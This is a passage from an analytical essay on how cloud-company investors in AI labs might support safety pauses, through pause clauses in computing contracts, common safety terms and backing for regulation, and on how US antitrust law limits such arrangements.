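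The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophe. Suppose a pause would take $50 billion off Anthropic's value. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, so its shareholders would gain from the pause only if it cut the chance of a ruinous catastrophe by more than about 4.5 percentage points. Amazon would bear 14.6 percent of the loss, or $7.3 billion, and was worth roughly $2.8 trillion that November. If the catastrophe would ruin Amazon too, a cut of only about 0.26 points would be enough for Amazon to break even. Lost cloud sales and Amazon's unconverted notes would raise that figure, but probably not to 4.5 points.

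The reasoning works less well for a hyperscaler when the harms are smaller, as most harms from AI are. If criminals use AI to attack hospitals, or companies use it to replace bookkeepers, the costs fall mainly on people and firms that Amazon doesn't own. Amazon keeps the sales and may also sell the hospitals better security. The reasoning fits index funds better, because they hold shares in insurers, banks and hospital chains as well as large stakes in the cloud companies. They have votes at Amazon and Microsoft, but Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes.

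Such owners can ask for a rule as well as for changes at one company. Andrus and Simpson describe how CalPERS, California's public pension fund, used its positions on regulators' advisory boards to argue for mandatory climate reporting.

The theory also has a political drawback. *A Welfare Function for Shareholder Engagement* (2021), a comment on Condon's article, discusses power and anticompetitive conduct. Those issues are more pressing for AI, because if three cloud companies set the pace of the field, even for good reasons, their chief executives would be making a decision that affects everyone.

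### What a hyperscaler could offer

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on responsible development: the companies trust one another, they gain when all of them cooperate, a company that cooperates alone loses little, a company that cheats gains little, and all of them lose a great deal if nobody cooperates. An investor in several labs can't easily create trust, but its contracts can reduce what a careful lab loses and what a careless one gains.

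A cloud company could keep funding a lab through a pause. If the lab stopped training because of a safety problem, the deadlines for its next payments and its minimum spending would move back by the length of the pause. If Anthropic used none of its contracted computing for three months, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would together receive about $8.6 billion later than planned. That is about 4 percent of what Amazon alone expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.

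A lab might claim a safety pause whenever sales were weak, so an outside evaluator would have to confirm the reason, and the contract would have to limit how long a pause could last. If Amazon rented the chips freed by the pause to OpenAI for training, the pause would speed up Anthropic's main rival. Letting the paused lab use them for safety research would be better. Felstead suggests shared computing for safety work as one form of cooperation between labs.

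A cloud company could also put the same safety terms in every lab's contract. These might require outside testing before release, prompt reports of dangerous incidents and a halt to training at an agreed danger level. Felstead describes similar arrangements between labs, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. If only one lab had to meet the terms, its rivals would gain an advantage, so Google would have to hold DeepMind to whatever it asked of Anthropic.

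The hyperscalers can press this request only as far as their bargaining power allows. Anthropic has enough cash to refuse new conditions on an investment, so the best time to ask is when a lab wants more chips. Even then, the lab might turn to SpaceX or Oracle, which might set no conditions. Equal terms are therefore more realistic for a young lab that depends on one supplier, and for the investor's own lab, than for OpenAI or Anthropic today.

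Of these requests, only support for a common rule would reach Meta and other labs in which the hyperscaler has no stake. It would require little of the investor until a government adopted the rule, which would then bind competitors as well. Neither Nadella's support for "deliberate pacing" nor the White House accord that Google signed amounts to support for such a rule. If a hyperscaler uses the labs' rivalry to justify its own speed, it would be fair to ask it to back a rule that would remove that justification.

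### Where competition law limits these requests

In the United States, an agreement between competitors to produce less is among the most serious breaches of antitrust law, and an investor that arranges one can be liable too. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three fund managers had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. The managers denied it, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Amazon would risk a similar charge if it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to slow their research together.

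Limiting competition for the sake of safety might still be illegal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the danger.

Putting equal terms in separate contracts also carries some antitrust risk. A company can be liable for organising a group of competitors if each signs on the understanding that the others will. Toys "R" Us lost such a case in 2000, after it persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to warehouse clubs. A cloud company would be safer if its terms covered testing and incident reports, and each lab signed regardless of what the others did. But a lab that doesn't know whether its rivals have signed has little assurance that it can hold back without falling behind.

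Giving up votes can make it harder for an investor to influence a lab's pace. US merger law is more lenient toward shares bought solely for investment, and an investor that presses a lab about its pace may find it harder to claim that it is passive.

Lobbying for a law is much safer than making a private agreement. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict competition. The law is less clear on cooperation that falls between the two. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that year. Felstead proposes new legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. Britain has a partial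 precedent in its competition authority's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements between competitors.

A pause clause in one lab's contract raises fewer legal problems, because a supplier that lets a customer pay later is not making an agreement between competitors. Google, Amazon or Microsoft could offer the clause in its next computing contract without waiting for a change in the law.
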